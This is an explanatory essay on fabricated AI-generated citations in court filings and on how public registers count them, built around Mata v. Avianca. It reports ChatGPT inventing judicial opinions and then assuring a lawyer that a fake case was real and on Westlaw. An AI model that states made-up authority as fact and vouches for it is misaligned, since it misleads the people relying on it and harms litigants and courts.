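# Court Filings with Fabricated Citations as Data on the Reliability of AI Models

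## How an invented citation becomes a recorded case

A fabricated citation is a reference to a court decision or other legal authority that does not exist. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce these in the correct legal format. Since 2023, courts have repeatedly found them in filings by lawyers and by pro se litigants, who represent themselves. Some judges describe the fabrications in their decisions, which researchers collect in public, searchable registers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how AI systems handle missing legal authority, reports 2,203 matters in one register, 1,264 of them from 2026.

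In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number rises each year. They contrast this rise with two predictions: that newer models would hallucinate less (a hallucination is false content that a language model states as fact), and that sanctions would deter careless filers. But the number could rise even if both predictions were right, so it is weaker evidence about the models than it seems. To see why, it helps to follow a false citation from a chatbot to a register. The best-documented example is still an injury claim against an airline.

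### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air transport. His lawyers wanted to respond that the airline's bankruptcy had "tolled" (paused) the time limit.

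Steven Schwartz, who did the legal work in *Mata v. Avianca*, had practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. Judge P. Kevin Castel described the prompts in his sanctions order of June 22, 2023. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it gave a general answer that cited no case law. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings, and for more cases. Each time, ChatGPT described decisions that no court had issued. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

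Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting paper under penalty of perjury and filed it on March 1. He had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. The court also searched and could not find several of them. In April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

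The lawyers gave the court more ChatGPT output, this time excerpts of opinions with judges' names, docket numbers and further citations. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The opinion starts with a claim for the wrongful death of one man, then describes another passenger who lost his seat to overbooking, and breaks off without a conclusion. A second invented opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent. The lawyers told the court they could not supply even an excerpt of one decision, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, but did not explain how a case in a printed law report could be missing.

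Schwartz admitted on May 25 that the cases came from ChatGPT. He also testified that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it. It is unclear from his testimony whether he looked before the first filing or only before the second. When he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, the answer was that it existed and was available on the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He added that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had owned up soon after Avianca's reply in March.

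### What a citation contains

A citation to a US case gives the location of the published decision. A library guide from Salisbury University labels the parts of a real one: *Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc.*, 60 F.3d 913, 915 (2d Cir. 1994). The number 60 after the case name is the volume. "F.3d" stands for the third series of the Federal Reporter; a reporter is a series of law reports. The decision begins on page 913, and 915 is the pincite, the exact page that supports the writer's point. The parentheses contain the court and the year. A reader with access to volume 60 can turn to page 913 and see whether the case is there.

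ChatGPT gave the invented case *Varghese* the citation 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). It has the right form and the volume exists, but page 1339 falls inside *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court that begins on page 1291. The docket number on the opinion belongs to another case, *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. Two of the three judges named on the opinion sit on the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and the third sits on the Fifth Circuit.

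Checking the address catches only some of the errors. The text of *Varghese* also cited *In re Rimstat*, a real decision about lawyers' misconduct, as if it dealt with the bankruptcy stay. That is a misrepresented authority, a real decision cited for a proposition it does not support. The text also included a false quotation, attributing words to the Supreme Court's decision in *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* that the decision does not contain. A reader has to open these cases, and sometimes read them in full, to find such errors. Damien Charlotin's register, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated decisions, one false quotation and seven misrepresented authorities for *Mata*. All eighteen errors are in a single row, so the number of recorded cases (cases that appear in a register because a court wrote about the error) differs from the number of errors.

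### Why a language model can cite a case that does not exist

A language model learns which words tend to follow others from a large body of text. Every citation in that text follows the same pattern of names, numbers and brackets, which is easy to learn. But the link between a particular case and its page number appears only where somebody cites that case.

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured the difference for academic references. He asked GPT-4.1, without any search tool, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and checked the hundred results by hand. Fifteen were correct in every detail, 68 matched a real paper but got details wrong, such as the co-authors or the journal, and 17 matched no real paper. The model reproduced more frequently cited papers more accurately, but near-verbatim recall began only at about 1,250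 citations. Titles and first authors were the first details to become accurate as citations increased. Volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for highly cited papers, and the accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. Some errors blended two or three similar records.

This was a small test of one model outside law, with an output format that discouraged the answer "I don't know". Still, the filings in *Mata* contain what look like similar blends. The real *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a Supreme Court decision at 516 U.S. 217, but ChatGPT placed it at 516 F.3d 1237. The real *In re BDC 56* is at 330 F.3d 111, but *Varghese* cites it at 330 B.R. 466. Both citations have the right name and volume number but the wrong reporter and page.

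Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general account. They compare two tasks: producing a valid statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid when half of the examples are valid and half are random errors. A model that does badly at the second must do badly at the first, by the inequality

error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

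Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with its training text. The last two terms are small when there are many wrong answers for each right one and the model has learned the statistics of its text well. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, the argument gives a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The page on which a court decision begins is similarly arbitrary.

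However, the floor may not apply to most legal citations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), the source of the birthday result, found no statistical reason for this first stage to produce hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles. A leading precedent appears in thousands of later opinions. The argument applies more strongly to an obscure ruling that one judge mentioned once, which is often what a lawyer with a difficult point hopes to find.

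Kalai and colleagues attribute the rest to how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so training for high scores favours guessing. Schwartz's prompts also encouraged guessing, because they asked for decisions supporting a proposition for which his side never produced a genuine authority. The useful answer was that the model had no such case to offer, and a better memory for page numbers would not have helped.

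Some models do decline to answer when they lack the information, and Anthropic has traced part of the mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default, and internal signals for familiar names that switch the refusal off. Asked about an unknown person, Michael Batkin, the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" signals, it replied that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention when the model has learned a name but little else about it. A famous airline or treaty in a legal prompt could plausibly switch off the refusal in the same way, though the experiments did not involve legal prompts.

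The error rate varies with the model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of academic references, found that citation accuracy differed widely among models with similar general scores. Two small models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, had the lowest hallucination rates but also gave far fewer citations per response. The error rate may also vary with the person asking. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without legal training describe their claims in lay terms or start from legal misconceptions, and that a model may build on those misconceptions. The paper offers this as a plausible assumption and does not measure it.

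In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a document collection, such as a legal database, and gives the results to the model before it answers. The model can then copy a real citation from the results, which makes a wholly invented case less likely. Its summary of the case can still be wrong, and if the search finds nothing useful, the model must still either guess or say it has no answer. *Commit or Abstain?* cites one evaluation in which commercial legal tools of this type hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and another in which general-purpose models did so on at least 58%. These were separate tests, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much retrieval helps. The paper also notes that in October 2026 a federal court was dealing with filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

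### From suspicion to a written decision

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Judge Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law.

A judge who suspects a breach can issue a show-cause order, which directs a lawyer or party to explain why the conduct did not violate the rule. The order does not decide whether there was a violation. In *Mata*, the judge issued the first such order on May 4, held the hearing on June 8 and ruled two weeks later. If the explanation fails, the judge may impose a sanction, such as striking out the filing, ordering a fine or a training course, making the offender pay the other side's costs, or referring a lawyer to the disciplinary authorities. In a warning,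 the judge tells the filer not to do it again but imposes no penalty. The distinction between a warning and a sanction is not firm. The official notes to Rule 11 list an admonition among the possible sanctions, but in two older cases that Castel cites, the judges admonished a lawyer and did not consider that a sanction.

Some false citations drop out at this stage even though someone has noticed them. When the opposing party asks for Rule 11 sanctions, the filer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and doing so may leave the judge with nothing to decide. When the judge considers sanctions without a request from a party, the courts of that circuit require subjective bad faith, which is more than careless research. Castel based his finding of bad faith largely on what the two lawyers did after the citations were questioned. A prompt correction can leave little trace. In the same case,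 the lawyers whom Schwartz and his firm hired to defend them accidentally listed three of the fake cases in their own table of authorities, then caught and corrected the mistake, which is recorded in a footnote.

A case does not need a sanction to enter a register, either. In May 2023 the Court of Appeal of Western Australia dismissed a pro se litigant's appeal in *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions* and observed in passing that some of his authorities were fictitious, but it imposed no penalty. Charlotin includes the case because his register covers cases in which a court has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. He states that it does not track fake citations more broadly.

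### The chain as a product

*Mata* passed through a series of gates, and a case that fails at any one of them never reaches the count. The expected number of recorded cases in a year is therefore a product:

recorded cases = F × e × s × d × w × r

| Factor | Meaning | In *Mata* |
|---|---|---|
| F | Number of AI-drafted filings, also called exposure | A filing researched through ChatGPT |
| e | Chance that the draft contains an error | ChatGPT supplied invented decisions |
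| s | Chance that the error survives the filer's own check | LoDuca read for style only |
| d | Chance that someone notices, or detection probability | Avianca's lawyers could not locate seven decisions |
| w | Chance that a court writes about it | Castel wrote a 34-page order |
| r | Chance that a register finds the decision | Charlotin's register lists it |

Each chance applies only to filings that passed the earlier gates. Thus d is the share noticed among filings whose errors the filer did not remove before submission.

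Only e describes the model, and even e is a mixture. If each citation has a 2% chance of being false and errors are independent, a draft with 10 citations has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, chance of containing at least one false citation. If the model improves until the chance per citation is 1%, but users are pleased with it and ask for 20 citations per draft, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, again 18%. The hallucination rate per document stays about the same even though the rate per citation has halved. In real filings errors tend to cluster, as they did in *Mata*, so the exact figures would differ, but a hallucination rate is still hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per citation or per document.

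The mix of users also affects e. Suppose a model's drafts contain an error 5% of the time when lawyers write the prompts and 25% of the time when pro se litigants do. If pro se litigants go from a fifth of users to half, e rises from 9% to 15%, even though the model hasn't changed.

A second invented example shows how this affects a trend. For simplicity, s, w and r all equal 1 in every year. Any other fixed values would shrink each year's count in the same proportion.

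| | AI-drafted filings | Share with an error | Share of those noticed | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 10,000 | 20% | 10% | 200 |
| Year two | 50,000 | 10% | 20% | 1,000 |

The count of recorded cases rises fivefold even though the error rate halves, because use grows by a factor of five and detection by a factor of two (5 × ½ × 2 = 5). An observer who saw only the two totals and treated them as a measure of the model would have to conclude that the share of drafts with an error had risen from 20% to 100%.

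The count can also fall while the error rate rises. If a third year brings another 50,000 filings and 20% contain errors, but the errors are subtler and readers notice only 5% of them, the count drops to 500 although the error rate has doubled. The kind of error a model makes affects how visible it is. Readers are more likely to notice seven decisions that nobody can find than a slightly wrong summary of one real case. If models move from the first kind of error to the second as e falls, d falls too, and the register would exaggerate the improvement.

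For a trend in the count to reflect a trend in model error, the other factors must hold steady. The number of AI-drafted filings must stay the same, or someone must know it well enough to divide by it. Filers must check their drafts as carefully as before, opponents and judges must notice the same share of the fabricated citations that remain, courts must be as ready to write about them, and the registers must search as thoroughly. Within e, the mix of users, prompts and tools and the number of citations per filing must also stay the same. Changes in these factors could cancel one another out, but nobody could tell without measuring them, and real values for most of the factors are hard to find.

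The delay between filing and decision is a smaller complication. The sanctions order in *Mata* came nearly four months after the filing, and Charlotin lists the case under the date of the order. After a new model comes out, courts keep issuing decisions for months about filings that used the old one.

### A comparison with drug side effects

Drug regulators have long had this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of suspected side effects from patients, doctors and companies in a database long known as FAERS, but many side effects are never reported. In explanatory slides, the FDA warns that the reports cannot establish how often a side effect occurs, and that publicity and a product's time on the market can both influence reporting. A newspaper story about a drug can therefore raise the number of reports even if its side effects are no more common than before.

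Legal registers also lack a denominator, and publicity probably affects them too. *Mata* was widely reported, and an opposing lawyer who has read about it has a reason to check the other side's citations that few had in 2022. The FDA has responded to these limits by using its reports for a different purpose. When it launched the new system, it said the reports could help identify possible safety signals, such as clusters of events that might point to an unknown risk. Legal registers can be used the same way for AI models. One well-documented case was enough to establish that ChatGPT could invent whole judicial opinions and that two lawyers could file them.

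The court record is better verified than the drug reports, because a recorded case normally rests on a judge's finding, while the FDA cautions in its slides that nobody has verified the information in a side-effect report. But the court record identifies the product less precisely. A side-effect report names a suspect drug, whose composition stays the same from year to year, whereas "ChatGPT" has been the name of a whole series of models since 2022. Often the record doesn't name the tool at all. In Charlotin's list, two of the 2023 cases next to *Mata* give the AI tool as "Unidentified" and "Implied".

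## The public registers of cases and how they are compiled

The last factor in the chain from chatbot to register, r, is the chance that a register's compilers find a decision once a judge has written it. Few people search for such decisions, and the largest register is mostly the work of Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis at HEC Paris and Sciences Po. He started it in April 2025, when he was discussing the limits of language models and realised how little data there was on hallucinations in law. It had grown to 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

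### What goes into Charlotin's register

The court's finding that a party relied on hallucinated content can be express or implied, but its discussion of AI must be more than a passing reference. An opponent's allegation of hallucination is not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, and calls this "a judgment call on my part".

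Some entries rest on little or no clear judicial finding. In *Warfield v. W.N. Morehouse Truck Line*, the trucking company told a federal court in Tennessee that the other side's filings cited cases that did not exist. The court noted the allegation, dismissed the case on jurisdictional grounds and imposed no sanction. The register lists one fabricated decision for this case. Another entry, from Manchester in May 2023, is based on a report in the *Law Society Gazette*, and Charlotin says it is unclear whether any formal decision exists.

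Each row gives the case name, the court, the date, the type of party, the AI tool, the nature of the hallucination, the outcome and any monetary penalty. The party is usually a lawyer or a pro se litigant, but a German expert witness and a Colombian judge also appear. Not every row concerns a citation. One records a fine that Brazil's electoral court imposed in April 2023, two months before the *Mata* sanctions, on a lawyer who had submitted a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

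A row in the register does not mean that the court punished anyone. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the register's spreadsheet on 12 October 2026 and counted 587 US rows involving lawyers, of which only 116 had a professional sanction marked.

Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags decisions. In a copy of the list from spring 2026, 50 rows are dated 4 to 17 November 2025, and Charlotin credits an outside source in 12 of them. Eight of the 12, all from US courts, came from Jesse Schaefer, and two Quebec cases came from a contributor called Courtready. A country's count may therefore depend on whether someone there sends in cases.

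Outsiders cannot easily judge how thorough the searches are. In *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026), Jukka Ruohonen analysed 719 entries, pointed out that the register has no open documentation of its data collection, and advised readers to treat the finer numerical details with caution.

### Growth, and why the newest months look low

Several sources give the register's total on a known date. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, has one from the month after the launch. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) each have one from the following December.

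| Date of the count | Cases listed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | Willison |
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | eDiscovery Today |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | eDiscovery Today |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill AI |
| 19 October 2026 | 2,203 | *Commit or Abstain?* |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

The list doubled between late December 2025 and mid-May 2026. But the totals count cases by the date Charlotin added them, and courts had written some of the decisions long before.

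In October, the register listed 2,203 cases, of which 1,264 dated from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. It had listed only 712 on 29 December 2025, so Charlotin added about 227 older decisions after the year ended, nearly a quarter of all the pre-2026 decisions he had found by October. He now seems to have almost finished adding older decisions, because Robert's figures for late November imply 944 from before 2026, only five more than in October.

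Statisticians call the gap between an event and its appearance in the records a reporting delay. Delays arise here because some courts publish slowly, a volunteer may find a decision months later, and Charlotin needs time to enter the cases. He told Bloomberg Government that he was adding five or six a day in December 2025, up from two or three in September, and that it was "starting to feel a bit too much". Some late additions may also come from a wider search, for example in a country he had not covered well before. The count for any month therefore keeps rising after the month ends, and the newest months always look too low because there has been less time to add their cases.

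Robert gives the number of cases in the register as 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He may be right, but there had been almost eight months since the end of the first quarter to add its cases to the register, and less than two since the end of the third.

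It would be fairer to compare the two quarters at the same age, and there is a rough figure for that. In late May 2026, about eight weeks after the first quarter ended, Charlotin spoke of a plateau of around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. If that describes the first quarter as it then stood, the later total of 462 means that it was between 76% and 87% complete. The third quarter was also about eight weeks old when Robert reported 376. If it was equally incomplete, its final count will lie between

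376 × 462/400 = 434 and 376 × 462/350 = 496.

The first number would be a small decline from 462, and the second would be an increase. The correction is crude because Charlotin was speaking in round numbers about the recent pace, and his software may have shortened the delay since then.

The register's total on 17 May, 1,455 cases, provides a second check. The register now has 1,406 cases from before April 2026 (944 + 462) and, if the second-quarter decisions were spread evenly, about 225 more from 1 April to 17 May, or roughly 1,630 in all. So about 175 decisions that courts had already written were still missing in mid-May. Correcting properly for this delay would require the date each row entered the register as well as the date of the decision. Anyone who had saved the spreadsheet every week could work out the entry dates.

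The growth since 2023 is far too large for reporting delay to explain. eDiscovery Today gives a reason to doubt that better searching explains it either. If searchers had simply become better at finding cases, they should also have found many from earlier years, but in December 2025 the register had 15 decisions from 2023 and 53 from 2024, compared with 622 from 2025.

This is a good argument about r, because old decisions stay in the databases and anyone can look for them later. Ten more months of searching also did not turn up a large backlog of lawyers' cases. Vaquill AI counts 4 US rows involving lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 (before 12 October). However, the argument does not apply to the earlier links in the chain. If a judge in 2023 overlooked a fabricated citation, or noticed it and wrote nothing, there is no old decision to find.

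### Lawyers and pro se litigants

Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases worldwide involve people who represent themselves. Among 1,492 rows for the United States, Vaquill AI counted 885 involving pro se litigants (59%) and 587 involving lawyers (39%). The rest mostly involved experts, judges and prosecutors.

The proportions have hardly changed. A year earlier, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, had found 160 pro se cases and 114 lawyer cases in the US part of the register, which makes 58% pro se. The number of US cases grew about fivefold over the following year. The lawyers' share stayed about the same even though lawyers face fines and professional discipline and have had plenty of warnings. Perhaps they became more careful but also used AI more. We cannot separate these two effects using the register, because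 it has no figures for how many filings either group drafted with AI.

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn downloaded the spreadsheet on 9 October 2025 and kept the 117 US cases whose rows named a lawyer, a federal defender or a paralegal. She removed two that actually involved pro se litigants and one duplicate, then read the court orders and searched dockets and firm websites to learn who the lawyers were and whom they represented.

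The 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Of these, 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, so 90% were solo or small. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 64 cases (56%) and defendants' lawyers in 35. The other 15, such as bankruptcy and probate matters, fit neither label. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT.

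Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical offender is a small or solo practice that represents a plaintiff and uses ChatGPT. This fairly describes the recorded cases with a known tool, but it doesn't show that small firms make more errors per filing. Small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, as she notes, and the figures don't include how many briefs each kind of firm files. Large firms may also be better at catching errors before filing, or at correcting them before a judge writes about them. The cases are not all independent, since five lawyers account for about a tenth of them, including one family-court lawyer whom judges called out four times in 30 days.

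### Registers with other rules

*GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), from the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession in Sydney, is the broadest academic collection that covers several countries. It contains 520 cases from ten common-law and mixed legal systems between January 2023 and September 2025. Of these, 319 are from the United States, 87 from Australia, 57 from Canada, 31 from the United Kingdom and 26 from the other six.

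The team searched more than two dozen legal databases for official records that mention suspected or confirmed use of generative AI in preparing a party's material. This rule is broader than Charlotin's because it includes cases in which the AI invented nothing. Some of the cases involve muddled arguments, defective documents or large volumes of paper. The broader rule probably helps explain why the team had 319 US cases by the end of September 2025, while Pfefferkorn's download from Charlotin's register nine days later had about 275 involving lawyers or pro se litigants.

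The UNSW report does not try to measure how common AI use is, and it calls its dataset the "tip of the iceberg". It lists several ways its searches can miss a case. A party may fix the problem before the hearing, after a judge or an opponent raises it. A judge may see no reason to mention AI in the final decision. Many courts publish only some of their decisions, and Australian courts that refer a lawyer to the regulator often leave out identifying details. The researchers could also use only records accessible from Australia.

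They also warn against reading the US total as a sign that Americans misuse AI more. PACER, the online record system of the US federal courts, gives the public broad access to case filings, including those made long before any final decision. Researchers can therefore find AI misuse in the United States that would go undetected in Australia, where filings are often not public. The large number of American courts and lawsuits raises the count further.

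Even so, the United States has about twelve times Australia's population but fewer than four times as many cases in this dataset. Open dockets would raise the American count, so something else must be raising the Australian one. The simplest guess is that the Sydney team searched hardest in Australia, where it found cases from 23 different courts, tribunals and commissions. Litigants in the two countries may also differ in how much they use AI, and the dataset can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

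The share of pro se litigants also varies between collections. They make up 68 of the 87 Australian cases, or 78%. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), the barrister Matthew Lee provisionally puts them at 64% of his British list, with lawyers at 18% and the rest mixed or unclear. Lee knew of two or three British cases in February 2025, and his list reached 100 entries in October 2026.

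His list includes suspected and disputed AI errors, and he stresses that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI. He counts entries, which are not necessarily separate judgments. About 45% of them come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, where many people appear without a lawyer. A register covering only the higher courts would probably show a larger share of lawyers, even if everyone behaved the same way.

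### How many decisions do the registers miss?

At least three lists track roughly the same kind of case in the United States. One is Charlotin's. The other two come from the main commercial databases, Lexis and Westlaw, which attach a notice to decisions that discuss false citations. They began doing this after *Mata*, in which Judge Castel appended the invented *Varghese* opinion to his order. Both databases loaded the opinion's text and added links to the citations in it, some of which led to other fake cases. Within days they removed the text and added disclaimers.

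The Westlaw notice now warns of "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel". The new Lexis one refers to "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". A subscriber can search for the wording of a notice and count the results, which is how UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) arrived at totals for early June 2026:

| List | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
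|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's register (US only) | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The federal numbers are within about 12% of one another, but Charlotin has more than twice as many state cases as Westlaw. The lists are evidently least complete for state courts, or their rules differ most there. The publishers' counts also depend on the exact wording of a notice. Westlaw changed its text in spring 2026, and the librarian who wrote the article noticed only because an automatic alert had stopped working. The new Lexis wording was not yet searchable, so the Lexis figure covers only decisions with the old wording.

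Researchers can use two such lists to estimate how many decisions are on neither. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If a fifth of a second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the pond.

For court decisions, let n1 and n2 be the sizes of the two lists, m the number of decisions on both, and N the unknown total. The share of the second list that also appears on the first, m/n2, should be about the same as the share of all decisions that appears on the first, n1/N. Setting these equal gives

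N = n1 × n2 / m

UNC Law Library gives the sizes of the lists but not the overlap m, the number of decisions they share, so its figures are not enough to calculate N. To find m, someone would have to match the lists case by case, without counting two different orders in one lawsuit as a match. The table uses Charlotin's 1,058 and the 889 from Lexis, with three invented values of m.

| Decisions on both lists (m) | On at least one list | Estimated total (N) | Estimated number on neither |
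|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 1,097 | 1,107 | 10 |
| 750 | 1,197 | 1,254 | 57 |
| 600 | 1,347 | 1,568 | 221 |

Each list is the same size in every row, but the number of decisions missing from both grows from very few to hundreds as the overlap between the lists shrinks.

The formula also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a decision on one is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That is doubtful here. Charlotin's row for *Montgomery v. AFL-CIO* quotes an editor's note about invalid citations in the decision, much like the publishers' notices. Jesse Schaefer supplied that case, and he or Charlotin presumably saw the note in a commercial database. Cases found by searching for the publishers' notices are already on a publisher's list, so adding them to Charlotin's register raises m and makes N too low.

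The lists can be dependent even if nobody copies, because some decisions are easier to find than others, and state-court decisions could well be the harder ones. Suppose there are 2,000 decisions, 1,000 easy to find and 1,000 hard, and each list independently includes 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each list then has 900 decisions. They share 640 easy ones and 10 hard ones, so m is 650 and the formula gives 900 × 900 / 650, or about 1,246, which is more than a third below the true total.

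The estimate could instead be too high if volunteers sent Charlotin only decisions that the publishers had failed to flag, because the overlap would then shrink.

The third list, Charlotin's, gives a partial test. If the Lexis and Westlaw lists overlapped by more than 669 decisions, the estimate from those two lists would fall below the 1,058 that Charlotin had already found. An overlap that large is quite likely, since both companies collect largely the same federal decisions. It would mean either that the two lists depend on each other or that Charlotin includes kinds of decision that the publishers do not flag. With all three lists matched, a statistician could also estimate some of the dependence between pairs, but not the number of decisions that all three miss for the same reason.

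The method could estimate r. If 750 of the 889 Lexis decisions were also in Charlotin's register, r for that register would be about 84%, subject to the same doubts about independence. The method could not estimate the number of false citations in filings, because the formula works only if every item has some chance of appearing on each list. A fabricated citation that nobody noticed, or that a lawyer quietly withdrew, has no chance of appearing because no judge wrote a decision about it.

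## Who notices false citations, and how they are missed

A judge can write about a false citation only after someone has looked it up. This is usually the opposing lawyer or someone in the judge's office, and either can finish their work without opening every case cited in a brief.

Bloomberg Government reports that opposing counsel often point out the invented cases and that judges sometimes discover them, but it gives no figures. Pfefferkorn included cases in which opposing counsel, the court or both had identified the errors, but did not say how many were in each group. Researchers could count them, since judges often explain in sanctions orders how the errors were found. Until they do, the best evidence about d, the detection probability, comes from cases in which a reader should have noticed a false citation but did not.

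### Opposing counsel

A lawyer answering a brief has good reason to look up its authorities, because an argument is much weaker if the case behind it does not exist. The lawyer's side may also be awarded money for finding false citations. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an Oregon appeal, *Williams v. Honl*, in which the court ordered the lawyers who had filed false citations to pay just over $8,000 to the side that found them. Other courts have awarded more. The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes four federal cases from the first quarter of 2026 in which judges awarded opponents a total of more than $225,000 in fees.

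Some lawyers who notice false citations warn the filer before telling the court. In April 2026 the firm Boies Schiller Flexner told Sullivan & Cromwell, its opponent in a New York bankruptcy case, that Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion contained errors. Sullivan & Cromwell reviewed its filings, reported the errors to the court and promised a corrected version. In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a co-defendant's lawyer wrote to the filer, who did nothing, and then to the judge, who eventually entered judgment against the filer's client. The brief had 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. A filer who ignores a warning is more likely to end up in a written decision than one who admits the errors, even if their drafts were equally bad.

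Other opponents do not notice the false citations. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over unpaid wages and commissions, and lost. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in her lawyer's opening brief on appeal were fabricated. The defendants' lawyers had answered the brief on its merits and seem to have learned of the fabrications only when the court ordered Noland's lawyer to explain himself. The court fined him $10,000, payable to the court, and awarded the defendants' lawyers nothing, partly because they had not reported the fabrications. Most of the cases cited for the false quotations were real, so a lawyer who checked only that each case existed would have found little wrong.

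False citations can go unnoticed even when a party has several opponents. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a woman who tripped on a loose brick sued both the landowner and the city. While preparing for oral argument, the appeal judges found at least three cases in her brief that seemed not to exist and ten citations that misrepresented the law. Neither defendant had mentioned them. The city's lawyer said she had read the brief but focused on the part about the city, according to the UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

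*Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, another case that Barago describes, is close to a controlled comparison of different readers, because the plaintiff and the court were the same. The plaintiff responded separately to two sets of defendants, and each response cited numerous nonexistent cases. Two defendants pointed this out in a joint reply. A third defendant's reply did not mention it, and the judge later refused to award him his fees.

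Sometimes neither side checks a filing before it reaches the court. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession reports that this happened in an Australian criminal case, *Director of Public Prosecutions v GR*, where the defence submissions contained nonexistent cases and invented quotations from a parliamentary speech. It reports that the revised submissions also contained AI errors.

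### Judges and their clerks

A judge who relies on an invented case risks reversal, so judges and the law clerks who research and draft for them have their own reason to check citations. But trial judges are busy and often ask one side's lawyer to write up the ruling.

Two fake cases entered a court order in *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a dispute over visits to a dog named Kyra. Leslie Munoz's lawyer cited *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden* in a letter to the lawyer for Munoz's former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos. *Twigg* does not exist, and the real *Teegarden* has a different citation and concerns financial support for a sick husband. Munoz then cited *Twigg* in a declaration to the court, and Torres disputed her facts but not her case law. In September 2024 the court denied Torres's request and told his lawyer to draft the order. She included both fake cases, and the court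 approved the order.

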